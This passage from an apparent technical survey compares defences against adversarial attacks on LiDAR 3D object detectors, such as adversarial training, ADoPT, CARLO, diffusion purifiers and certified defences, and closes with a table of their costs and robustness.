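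In theory, ADoPT and adversarial training also complement each other, because a detector trained on small shifts has no defence against a well-formed phantom object. ADoPT doesn't change the detector, so adding it requires no retraining, but its false alarms and delay would remain.

Combining adversarial training with CARLO could be counterproductive. Training on scans with points removed should help a detector find a car that has lost most of its points, but CARLO tends to delete those detections.

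The next table compares the defences with adversarial training on the five questions.

| Defence | Labels | Training cost | Running cost | Unfamiliar attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Yes | 2 times ordinary training with a one-round attack, 41 times with 40 rounds | None | Partial protection, measured mostly on single objects | Holds up against re-optimised rooftop objects; unclear for moved points |
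| Rotation and similar | No | None | Almost none | Helps against moved and added points, not removed ones | Fails against moved points |
| DU-AP | Probably not | Probably low | Small network, no published time | Not tested | Not tested |
| ATOP | Unclear on LiDAR | Adversarial training of a GAN | Larger than LENet | Not tested on LiDAR | Not tested on LiDAR |
| Diffusion purifiers | Not in principle | A large generative model | Many passes per scan | Unclear on LiDAR | Unclear on LiDAR |
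| ADoPT | No, but setting thresholds takes attacked scans | None in advance | 0.7 to 2.1 seconds | Injected objects only | Not tested |
| CARLO | No | None | A ray check for each box | Fails at a distance and against removal | Fails, and can delete real objects |
| Certified defences | Yes, for the underlying classifier | Often training with noise | Usually tens of thousands of passes | Proven within the budget, nothing beyond it | Proven within the budget, nothing beyond it |
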